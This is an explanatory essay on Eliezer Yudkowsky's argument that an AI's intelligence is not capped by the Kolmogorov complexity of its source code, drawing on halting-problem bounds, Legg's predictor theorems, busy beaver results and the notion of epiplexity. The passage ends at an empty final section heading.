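# Yudkowsky's "Complexity and Intelligence": can a mind exceed its source code?

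## Why would anyone think a program cannot outgrow its source code?

*Complexity and Intelligence* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 3 November 2008. It answers an argument against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The argument is that a program cut off from the world can never become more complex than the source code its programmers wrote, and so can never become more intelligent either. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics about complexity but denies that it limits intelligence in this way. The only limit he accepts is that a mind without senses could not surpass the mathematical ability of a civilisation unimaginably larger than ours, which a short program could in principle simulate.

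The argument depends on a technical sense of "complexity". In ordinary speech the word suggests a huge machine with many gears, but by the mathematical measure some enormous machines are simple.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its bound

A Turing machine is an idealised computer: a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols, one at a time, on a tape that never runs out. Some Turing machines are universal, which means that they can run any program that any other computer can run. Pick one of these and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

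K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Marcus Hutter's *Algorithmic information theory* (2007) illustrates this with two strings of 64 binary digits. The first can be described briefly as "01" written 32 times. The second begins 1100100001100001 and continues with no visible pattern, so presumably the shortest way to describe it is to write it out.

The choice of U matters a little. A program written for another universal machine V runs on U if you put an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, so the complexities of x measured on U and on V differ by at most a fixed constant. For a string of 64 digits, that constant could exceed the differences being compared, but it hardly matters for a string of a billion digits.

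Most strings resemble the patternless one. There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Random noise therefore has about the highest complexity possible for its length. The notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives this as a reason to doubt that K is a useful measure of complexity.

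Hutter says "presumably" because no program can compute K for every string. The notebook page proves this by supposing that some program P could. Then we could write a program V that goes through all strings in order of length, uses P to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds V's own length. But if P is correct, no program as short as V can print that string, so P cannot exist. In practice, people can show that a string is simpler than it looks by finding a short program for it, but they have no general method for showing that it is complex. The argument against self-improvement is therefore about limits in principle, and nobody could check it by measuring an AI's complexity to see whether it rises.

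The limit itself comes from a simple inequality. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

where c is a small constant. To see why, take the shortest program for x and the shortest program for f, and add a few fixed instructions to run the first and feed its result to the second. Together they make a program that prints f(x), and the shortest such program cannot be longer than this one. Now let x be the source code of a program that takes no input, and let f be the interpreter that runs it. The interpreter is the same for every program, so its length disappears into the constant, and what remains is that the output of a program has at most the complexity of its source code, plus c.

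Yudkowsky uses an imaginary tournament to show how strange this can look. A program defines an artificial biology with its own genes, simulates 10^44 organisms (one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete, and prints the highest scorer after a preset number of generations. By Kolmogorov's measure, the winner is no more complex than the code that specifies the biology, the contest and the number of generations, even though anyone watching would expect the organisms to grow more intricate with every round. This is because the code is itself a description of the winner, though one that takes a very long time to unpack.

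If someone made a few million random changes to the simulation, its Kolmogorov complexity would rise sharply, because an exact description would have to list them all. Changes made according to a compact rule would add very little, because the description could include the rule instead of the list. Random damage is therefore the fastest way to raise an organism's Kolmogorov complexity, which suggests that the measure has little to do with how well the organism works.

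### The argument against self-improvement

Yudkowsky's post gives the argument in running prose. Laid out as premises it comes to this:

1. An AI that improves itself without outside help is a closed system, that is, a program that receives no input after it starts and has no source of true randomness.
2. A closed system cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a less intelligent one.
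4. Therefore an AI cannot make itself more intelligent without outside help.

Anyone who accepts this should expect an AI to need a rich stream of sensory data before it can mature. Yudkowsky replies to premise 3. The most serious support for that premise is a theorem that limits how many programs a solver of a given complexity can correctly classify as halting or running forever.

He names no opponent, though he does remark that the argument has supporters among people who can write proofs about complexity. It was certainly in circulation. On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney asked the subscribers of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. In that message, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney ruled out genetic algorithms, in which an outside test picks the winners, and also agents that receive advice from outside. The agents had to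 work out for themselves how to become more intelligent. Among the arguments against the possibility Mahoney listed this one: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." (Algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity.)

Premise 1 looks artificial, because hardly any real AI is closed, but Mahoney had a reason for it. In a message of 16 September 2008, which another subscriber quoted in a later reply (Denis 2008), Mahoney proposed that recursive self-improvement should mean improvement that uses no information beyond what the system started with. Mahoney wanted this condition to exclude human education, evolution, economic development and ordinary machine learning, which would otherwise count. However, a proof of impossibility would then cover only closed systems, which AI developers don't have to build.

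The June message contains a second argument, which is easy to confuse with the first: an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting could count as part of the process of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all. This proof depends wholly on crediting a program with whatever its descendants do, and uses no theorem about complexity. Yudkowsky mentions the idea in a parenthesis in his post and compares it to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a formidable physicist. The comparison seems about right. If "can solve" includes "can build something that solves", the proof works, but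 it no longer rules out anything that people mean by self-improvement.

People keep making the complexity argument. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies to a version about prediction from a Twitter user, @atroyn, which assumes that a program that models the world better must have higher complexity. The reply identifies this assumption, another form of premise 3, as the mistake.

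### An older worry about machines that build machines

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an intuition older than the mathematics. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, discussed it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that two opposite conclusions can each seem obvious. One is that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds, as a machine tool is, because it must contain a full description of the product and also rules for putting it together. The other is that complication can increase, because living things descend from ancestors far too simple to have contained a description of them.

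Von Neumann's solution was to propose that automata with fewer than some critical number of parts can build only automata simpler than themselves, but larger ones can build automata as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He thought the critical number was in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

Later writers on recursive self-improvement count this passage among the founding statements of their subject. Yampolskiy's survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) sets it beside I. J. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion". The passage is consistent with the bound on K because von Neumann's "complication" is a different idea from Kolmogorov complexity, which was first defined in general form in the 1960s. Complication, an idea he called "vague, unscientific, and imperfect",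 concerned how involved a thing's purposeful operations are. K measures the length of a description and leaves out what the thing can do. If each machine simply prints the next, K can't explode, because each generation adds at most the constant c, however many parts the machines have.

Experience with learning programs had also been discouraging. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many AI researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of believing that a learning program could go on improving itself without limit. They had watched such programs for decades, and the best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, started promisingly and then stalled. Hall disagreed with these researchers, mainly because the scientific community as a whole seems to learn without any fixed ceiling. But a theorem that appeared to explain the failures must have been welcome to readers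 who remembered them.

### The machine that counts its own copies

Another SL4 subscriber, Mark Nuzzolilo, wrote a reply that assumed Mahoney's statement about Turing machines was true. On 22 June, Peter de Blanc answered that the assumption is false. De Blanc's proof, which Thomas McCabe (2008) quoted in full two days later, needs only a machine with a serial number.

Suppose machine 1 prints a copy of itself with the model number in its memory increased by one, machine 2 does the same, and so on forever. This produces infinitely many different machines. Let K be the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many programs are K bits long or shorter, so only finitely many machines have complexity K or less, and some machine in the series must have complexity greater than K. Let machine N be the first that does. Its parent, machine N − 1, has complexity K or less, so it prints a machine more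 complex than itself.

This is correct, and it is consistent with the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c, because the increase at any one step fits inside the constant. But the constants add up over generations. Machine n can be described by giving machine 1 and the number n, and large numbers take more bits to write than small ones. After a million generations, n can add at most about 29 bits to the description.

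McCabe granted the point but thought it irrelevant. He cited the inequality, with a link to Hutter's article, and then asked why anyone who wants to build an AI should care about K. A billion personal computers probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of that of a single one. If they are exact copies, the difference is tiny, since describing a billion of them takes only some 40 bits more than describing one. Yet nobody would say that a billion computers are about as useful as one, or have about the same capacity for thought. McCabe added that the input to any real device is hugely complex anyway, which makes the issue moot. In November, Yudkowsky also argued that more complexity does not mean more ability, which is an attack on premise 3. He did not use McCabe's point about input, which is an objection to premise 1. His post takes the closed system as given and argues that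 giving it sensory input would do little for its mathematical ability.

De Blanc's target was premise 2, and on that premise Yudkowsky's post is less careful than the SL4 thread.

### How much complexity can a closed system gain?

Yudkowsky writes that "no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity", and that this follows from the definition. Whether it follows depends on what one measures.

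He is right, up to the constant, about the output of a program that halts. The tournament is such a program, because its source code specifies the number of generations.

Suppose instead that the tournament has no last generation, and that somebody stops it after t steps and looks at the memory. Describing what is there now takes both the source code and the number t. Scott Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* (2011) makes this point about physical systems. A deterministic system's starting state, its rules and t completely determine its present state, so its complexity can grow, but at most like the logarithm of t. Hutter's article gives a more exact figure. In a self-delimiting code, where the end of each number is marked so that other data can follow it, writing n takes at most about log n + 2 log log n bits, with logarithms to base 2. For a trillion steps (t = 10^12), that is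 about 40 bits plus another 10, or roughly 50.

Mahoney found the same rate of growth in a formal model, reported by Yampolskiy, in which each program in a sequence prints a successor that does better at a fixed goal. The complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. In the same paper, Yampolskiy repeats without comment the older statement that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Strictly speaking, that statement conflicts with Mahoney's result, but the difference is a few dozen bits.

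The definition of a closed system excludes true randomness because randomness would let a program become more complex than its source code. A program that recorded one fair coin flip per step would gain about a trillion bits of complexity in a trillion steps. The "random" numbers that ordinary software produces are not truly random, since a short formula and a starting value generate all of them.

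The largest exception is in Yudkowsky's own post. He supposes that the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a placeholder figure, and that a program containing them computes the entire universe, including its whole history and every quantum branch. If the laws also determine the universe's initial state, that universe has a complexity of 500 bits. The Earth alone has far more, because a program that prints only the Earth must also specify where in the universe to find it. With so many branches, specifying that location would take about as many bits as listing the positions of all the Earth's atoms.

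A simpler example of the same effect is a program of a few lines that prints every string of a million binary digits, from all zeros to all ones. The complete list is very simple, but almost every entry on it has a complexity close to a million bits, because picking out one entry takes as much information as writing it down.

So a part can be far more complex than the whole that contains it, and a mind inside a program would be a part. In this literal sense the mind can be more complex than its source code, and premise 2 fails for minds, which the argument was supposed to be about. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this when he says that a person who wrote a 400-bit universe, being "only one particular brain", would be much more complex than the vast civilisation that arose in it.

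The exception requires extremely long computations. In a Turing machine that has run for a trillion steps, any unbroken stretch of the tape can be identified by three numbers that give the step at which to look and where the stretch begins and ends. Each number takes at most about 50 bits, so the stretch's complexity can exceed the source code's by at most about 150 bits. For a surplus of a million bits, the machine would have to run for a number of steps more than 100,000 digits long. In every case, the additional bits record which part of the computation someone has picked out, and a million coin flips would also supply a million bits.

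## Does a program's complexity limit the problems it can solve?

The best support for premise 3, that a more intelligent program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity, comes from the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Solving cases of this problem is a reasonable test of mathematical ability because many mathematical questions reduce to it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these numbers in turn and stops at the first exception will halt only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could decide whether it halts could settle the conjecture.

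No program can solve the halting problem for all programs, but one may solve it for all programs of N bits or fewer. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky grants his opponents a theorem that N can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a small constant.

### The ceiling on halting solvers

Yudkowsky leaves out the proof, but it is short. Suppose H is a halting solver up to N. Then we can write a program D that does the following:

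1. List every program of N bits or less.
2. Use H to cross out the ones that never halt.
3. Run all the others to the end and collect their outputs.
4. Print the first string, in order of length, that is missing from the collection.

No program of N bits or less prints that string, so its complexity is greater than N. But D prints it, and D consists only of H, the number N and some fixed instructions. Therefore

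N < K(H) + log N + 2 log log N + c

where the two logarithmic terms are again the cost of writing down N. (A version of D that measures its own length, instead of storing N, gets rid of them and leaves only the constant.) D needs the solver for step 2, since without it D would sooner or later start a program that runs forever and never get to step 4.

An article in Scientific American uses similar reasoning to show that the halting problem has no general solution. If it had one, an N-bit program could use it to produce a number that no program shorter than about 100N bits can produce.

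This theorem appeals to people who doubt that an AI can improve itself, because a closed system can barely raise its own complexity and so can barely raise this limit. To decide halting for larger and larger programs, it would apparently need information from outside.

### A bucket of random bits and a light in the sky

Yudkowsky's first reply is that the last step does not follow. The theorem implies that a solver up to N needs a complexity of about N, but not that a more complex program will solve more. He points out that swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would also raise a mind's complexity. Similarly, pasting a million coin flips into a program's source code as a comment would raise the code's complexity by about a million bits without changing what the program does.

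This refutes the advice to open the AI to the world for the sake of complexity. It doesn't yet refute premise 3, which says only that complexity is necessary. A critic can accept everything about the bucket and still hold that a closed system's complexity limits the problems it can solve.

Yudkowsky considers whether outside information could help by imagining a light in the sky that flashes on or off to answer halting questions correctly. A mind that can see the light is not a closed system, so nobody can prove that it won't solve the halting problem. The mind can check a signal that a program halts by running the program until it stops, but no amount of waiting will confirm a signal that a program runs forever. Its designers would therefore have to build it to trust the light, and the light would have to be right by luck. If the laws of the universe are computable, no light in it can answer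 every halting question correctly, because a program that simulated the universe could then read off the answers.

A mind could justifiably believe a proof written in the sky, because it could check the proof. But a mind with unlimited memory could have found the same proof without seeing it, by listing every sensory experience it could have within some bounded number of steps, along with its own reaction to each. The list would include the proof. Yudkowsky concludes that the senses can hardly ever give a mind *justified* mathematical knowledge that it could not in principle have reached alone. He needs the word "justified" because the list also includes every fallacious proof and every light that flashes wrong answers. The mind can reject the bad proofs by checking them, but it has no general way to identify the light that flashes correct answers.

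### A civilisation in 400 bits

The second thought experiment targets premise 3 more directly. Someone writes a short program, of perhaps 400 bits, that simulates an enormous universe. Intelligent life evolves there, and over an immense time its descendants build an economy that spans galaxies, in which vast minds exchange what they have learned. Then the program flashes a giant message across the sky with a mathematical problem, instructions for replying, and a threat to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong.

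The Kolmogorov complexity of this simulated universe, including everything its inhabitants have discovered, is 400 bits. Yet the inhabitants would presumably be far better at mathematics than we are. Yudkowsky traces their ability back through a chain of induction. They formed their later beliefs by interpreting observations using earlier beliefs about how to learn. The first of those beliefs came from brains that natural selection had shaped by keeping what worked, and natural selection came from the simulated physics. He thinks that human mathematics has the same kind of origin, and that we still depend on such a chain even though we can look at the stars.

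None of this contradicts the theorem. If we sent the civilisation other 400-bit programs and asked whether each one halts, it would fail on some of them. The whole civilisation's limit as a halting solver is therefore about 400 bits.

Nobody has written such a program, so the example depends on how plausible one finds it. Its main support is that our own universe, whose laws seem to fit on a sheet of paper, has produced mathematicians. Both thought experiments also assume unlimited computation, which no real AI has.

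### The 500-state machine

Yudkowsky's further reply does address the critic who says only that complexity is necessary. The theorem gives an upper bound. It constructs a problem that a given solver gets wrong, but this is no reason to think that solvers come anywhere near the bound. If actual minds are far below their bounds, they can improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with Turing machines, measuring their size by the number of states, which are roughly the rows of a machine's rule table. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if some 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

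Such a machine exists. Suppose you have seven programs and know that exactly four of them halt, but not which four. You can run all seven in parallel, one step of each in turn, until four have stopped. The other three will never halt. The same method works for all programs of N bits or less. There are fewer than 2^(N+1) of them, so the number that halt fits into N + 1 bits. A program that contains this number and a few fixed instructions is a halting solver up to N, and its length is only N plus a constant. So for every N, there is a solver that comes close to the ceiling.

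States are harder to economise on than bits, because a Turing machine can't read its own rule table as data. A reader who raised the problem in the comments under Yudkowsky's post first claimed that a 500-state machine could cover all machines of up to 400 states, but this difficulty led the reader to lower the figure to 100. That figure relies on an older theorem that some machine with 3n + 6 states prints an unbroken row of 1s at least as long as the longest run of any halting n-state machine. For n = 100, that takes 306 states, leaving 194, which are enough to simulate any given 100-state machine for that many steps and report whether it has stopped. *Improved Bounds for Functions Related to Busy Beavers* (Ben-Amram and Petersen, 2002) had already reduced 3n + 6 to n plus a term that grows more slowly than n, so the ceiling is nearly tight for large machines too. Yudkowsky's post now has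 the words "but see this comment" beside the passage.

Despite the mistake, Yudkowsky still seems right that the vast majority of 500-state machines that look like halting solvers can't solve the problem for machines of anywhere near 500 states. The counting solver exists, but nobody could knowingly write it for a large N, because nobody knows the count. If a programmer guesses too high, the solver runs forever because no more programs halt. If the guess is too low, it stops early and wrongly reports that some slow program never halts. Running all the programs for longer could reveal that error if another one halts. But if none does, the count may be right, or the next program may need another trillion years to halt.

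Like the light in the sky, the stored count gives the program bits that it cannot check and has to trust, and that happen to be correct, though there are only N of them. So Yudkowsky's first thought experiment already contained the counterexample to his guess. It also shows that the slogan "more complexity doesn't solve more" needs a qualification, since most additional bits are useless but these are as useful as bits can be.

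### Predictors

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved similar results about prediction, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and outputs a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. Legg sets no limit on a predictor's time, memory or data, and considers only sequences that some program can generate.

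The first result supports Yudkowsky's view. A sequence that starts with a billion patternless bits and continues with zeros forever has a complexity of about a billion bits. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns this sequence after getting roughly half of the first billion bits wrong, so a trivial predictor can learn sequences of any complexity. This example is somewhat unsatisfying because the predictor learns nothing about the complicated part. But a single simple predictor can also learn every sequence that endlessly repeats a block of symbols, however long and patternless the block is.

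The next result supports the critic. For any predictor p, we can write a program that runs p and outputs the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence makes p wrong at every step, and it is hardly more complex than p, because the program that generates it is p with a few added instructions. If the predictor uses randomness, the program can estimate which symbol it is less likely to guess and output that one, which holds the predictor's success rate to about chance.

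Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The sequence built to defeat p can't be one of them, so its complexity is greater than n. That sequence is at most a constant more complex than p, so p's complexity must be at least n minus that constant.

Legg also showed that such predictors exist and need not be much larger than this. The construction again stores a count, here the number of programs of n bits or less that produce output forever. At each step, the predictor runs all programs of that size in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, picks one whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts the next symbol in that output. The wrong candidates drop out as the sequence gets longer. The predictor's complexity is at most n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) plus a constant, or about 1,021 bits plus the constant for n = 1,000.

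Legg proved that beyond some size, nobody can find these powerful predictors by doing mathematics. A program could search through all the proofs in a reliable formal system until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then print that predictor. The search program has to contain the axioms and n, but n takes only about log n bits to write. If the search succeeded for a large enough n, a short program would have printed a predictor that no short program can print. So no such proof exists, even though the predictor does. Legg estimated that this happens from n of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. The same reasoning applies to halting solvers, so mathematical skill would not help anyone knowingly write the counting solver.

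### What the critic can keep

A critic can use Legg's theorem to defend a weaker, true version of premise 3, that a program needs a complexity of at least about N to solve *every* problem of complexity up to N. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors are necessarily complex. The paper extends this to reinforcement learners, programs that choose actions to maximise a reward, because they have to predict what their actions will lead to.

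But covering every problem is a strange way to measure intelligence. A halting solver that gets a single 7-bit program wrong is a solver up to 6 bits at best, even if it is right about every other program anyone will ever write. A mathematician judging the system would care much more about those other programs.

The problems that require a complex predictor are also very unusual. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol. After reading n symbols, the predictor runs every program of n bits or less for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches. We could replace 2^n with 2^(2^n) or a computable function that grows even faster. So only sequences that are practically impossible to compute can require a complex predictor, and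 the ability to handle them is probably not what separates a more intelligent mind from a less intelligent one.

Opening the system to the world would not obviously help with the hard cases, because the program needs a particular number that nobody can check and that no ordinary camera or library supplies. I think the result leaves Yudkowsky's conclusion intact but corrects one of his intuitions. The ceiling is real and some programs reach it, but a closed AI could become far more capable before the ceiling mattered.

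### How far has anyone got?

Busy beaver numbers give some idea of how far below the ceiling people are. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape. Anyone who knows BB(n) can tell whether a given n-state machine halts from a blank tape, by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that this is why BB(n) grows faster than any computable sequence.

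The largest known value is BB(5) = 47,176,870. According to *BB(6)* on BusyBeaverWiki, a wiki for researchers on the problem, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for that many steps in September 1989, but the proof that no halting five-state machine runs longer came only in 2024. In July 2026, researchers, with help from the AI model Claude, finished translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026).

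Nobody knows the value of BB(6). Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the lower bound from 2022 was already too large to write in decimal notation, even with a digit on every atom in the universe. In June 2025 a contributor who goes by mxdys raised it to 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. Here 10↑↑m means a tower of m tens, each the exponent of the one below. We read the expression from the right, and each tower's value is the height of the next. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided, or 608 if we count equivalent machines once. AI systems have helped to settle many of the recent cases. Whether Antihydra, one of the remaining machines, halts depends on a question that resembles the Collatz problem, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1.

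A five-state rule table fits into about 46 bits and a six-state table into about 58. After more than sixty years of work on the problem, people have completely solved it only up to somewhere between 46 and 58 bits. An AI with a million bits of source code has a ceiling of about a million bits. Constants and differences between programming languages make the comparison less exact, but hardly enough to close a gap that large.

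Yudkowsky accepts one limit, the mathematical level of his simulated civilisation, and thinks it would put BB(100) out of a closed mind's reach. This claim needs the same correction as the 500-state guess, because a fairly short program does print BB(100). The program contains the rule table of the longest-running 100-state machine, which takes at most about 1,730 bits, and instructions to run that machine and count its steps. The mind would lack a way to recognise the right table.

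He also guessed that humanity's descendants, given infinite space and time, might agree on the busy beaver numbers for machines with up to 15 or perhaps 20 states, but "surely not 100". He reasoned that a machine with fewer than 100 states could contain a civilisation as powerful as theirs, and that they could not expect to work out everything such machines do. He was willing to bet that some halting machine with only about 15 states already contains a vast civilisation.

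These guesses resemble a more exact question that mathematicians have studied: from which n onwards can the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, no longer settle the value of BB(n)? One can build a machine that searches through all proofs from these axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove this, so they can't prove the value of BB for that number of states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory can't settle, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the figure had fallen to 432 by August 2025, and a series of improvements in October 2026, some of them found with ChatGPT, reduced it to 215.

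The threshold could be anywhere from 6 to 215, so we can't yet choose between 15, 20 and 100. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. After the new bound on BB(6) in 2025, he wrote in the comments under *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate, whatever it had been. That fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that very small machines can be very hard to understand. But Yudkowsky's guess was about agreement, which is a looser standard than proof from one set of axioms. Most mathematicians already believe that ZF is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts. Their descendants might come to accept stronger axioms that settle more values of BB.

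## Can a closed system make itself more capable?

The halting ceiling leaves a closed system a lot of room to improve, but doesn't show how it could do so. The system can mainly gain speed, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. A program of a given length counts the same whether it finishes in a second or runs for longer than the universe has existed. A system that learns to answer a question in a second, when it used to take a century, may have almost exactly the same complexity as before.

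### A short program that proves the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

Some proof of the hypothesis nevertheless has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can list all possible texts in order of length, run a proof checker on each, and print the first one that proves the hypothesis. It needs only the checker, a statement of the hypothesis and a loop. Such search programs can be very small. For example, the 215-state machine that halts only if set theory contains a contradiction has a rule table of about 4,200 bits. A checker for Lean is larger, but still tiny compared with 17 million lines.

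Nobody could have proved the hypothesis this way. Even if the shortest proof had only 10,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100, the program would have to go through roughly 10^20,000 texts to reach it. Checking a finished proof is easy by comparison. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within a day, after dozens of people had compiled it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Lean's own checker found no errors in any of the proof's 175,187 files, and that a separately written checker found none in the 1,484,729 statements and definitions that the theorems depend on. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November.

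A reader of Yudkowsky's post had made the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem. Some proof of that theorem has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than a well-known formal proof in basic calculus, yet no mathematician would call it simpler. The reader was objecting to Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of simplicity, particularly in Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. But the example supports Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement. If a system can go from the axioms to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without becoming more complex, then being unable to become more complex doesn't stop it from making discoveries of that size.

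### Builders and the things they build

Yudkowsky answers the claim that a builder must be as smart as what it builds with a remark about Einstein's mother, and this answer also depends on time. He grants that a planetary ecology may be "implicit" in a single self-replicating strand of RNA in a tidal pool. But in any given period the ecology can do far more than the strand, and that is the comparison people care about.

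The Twitter user @atroyn also left out time. As quoted in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. The argument is that predicting more of the world means expressing more of its complexity, so a program p1 could improve itself only by outputting a more complex program p2, which it cannot do.

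The reply to @atroyn points out that a nearly ideal reasoner can be short. It needs a prior (the assumptions it starts with) and a rule for updating on evidence. A worse reasoner can be much longer, because an exact description of it has to include each of its mistakes. One commenter imagined two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and is shorter and more accurate.

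@atroyn's argument may have a defence against such examples, because it treats p1's complexity as the minimum for intelligence at that level. Some commenters took this to mean that p1 is the shortest program that predicts at least as well as p1 does. The conclusion would then nearly follow, because every better predictor would be at least as complex as p1, and the programs p1 can output exceed its own complexity by at most a small constant. But programmers are very unlikely to write the shortest possible program for a given level of accuracy, and they wouldn't want it if it were as slow as the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

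Another commenter compared two versions of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One version has played a single game and the other 10^20 games. Their source code differs only in the about four characters that set the number of games, so their complexity is practically the same. Yet the experienced version is better at Go for anyone who wants to play now rather than wait for 10^20 games to finish.

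### Information for observers in a hurry

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) treats AlphaZero as an example of a paradox. A deterministic computation can't appreciably increase Kolmogorov complexity or Shannon entropy (the unpredictability of a random process's outcome). Yet AlphaZero started with only the rules and a short learning algorithm, without any human games, and ended up with megabytes of learned numbers and superhuman play. It seems absurd to conclude that it learned almost nothing.

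Finzi and colleagues trace the paradox to an assumption in both theories, that whoever looks at the data has unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers with limited time. Let X be the data and T the time limit, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data within T. With the help of P, we can record the data in two parts: P itself, which takes |P| bits, and then whatever P failed to predict, which takes log 1/P(X) bits. The best program is the one that makes the expected total smallest:

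P* = argmin { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, |P*|, and measures how much structure the observer can learn. The other part, E[log 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random. For a million coin flips, the best program treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. For a string that repeats "01", both the epiplexity and the entropy are low.

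With these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can reliably tell from coin flips. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy rises by more than

n − k − nε(k) − c

where ε(k) is the tiny advantage that a fast program might have over guessing, and c is a constant. If G stretches 1,000 bits into a million, the output can therefore look almost 999,000 bits more random than the seed, although its Kolmogorov complexity is still only about 1,000 bits plus the length of G.

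This information is useless, though. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the epiplexity of such output stays close to a constant, so it contains almost nothing to learn. Both theorems assume that pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Their evidence that computation can create learnable structure comes from an experiment with elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models on 100 million tokens of this data to predict the last row from the first.

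Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern that the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Rule 30's output is so hard to predict that the models made no progress, so the entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was negligible. With rule 54, the models kept improving slowly as they received more computation. The data still contained a fair amount of apparent randomness, but the epiplexity was high.

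All three rules take eight bits to write down and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of the program nor the amount of computation accounts for the difference. An observer with unlimited time would need only the eight bits, because it could run the rule. An observer without enough time to run it has to learn whatever regularities the rule produces. Finzi and colleagues give the Game of Life as another example. Its rules concern only single cells on a grid, but they produce many kinds of moving objects, and a limited observer benefits from learning how these behave. A mind with limited time may therefore need to know much more than the program that generated its world contains.

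The mathematical support for this is still limited. Finzi and colleagues have proved only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length, and even that proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. They describe logarithmic growth as a very modest amount of structure, far less than some natural data seem to contain. The larger values come from measurements of neural networks during training. One of the two methods adds up how far the network's error was above its final level over the course of training, which roughly estimates how much that network absorbed. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

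### What thinking cannot reveal

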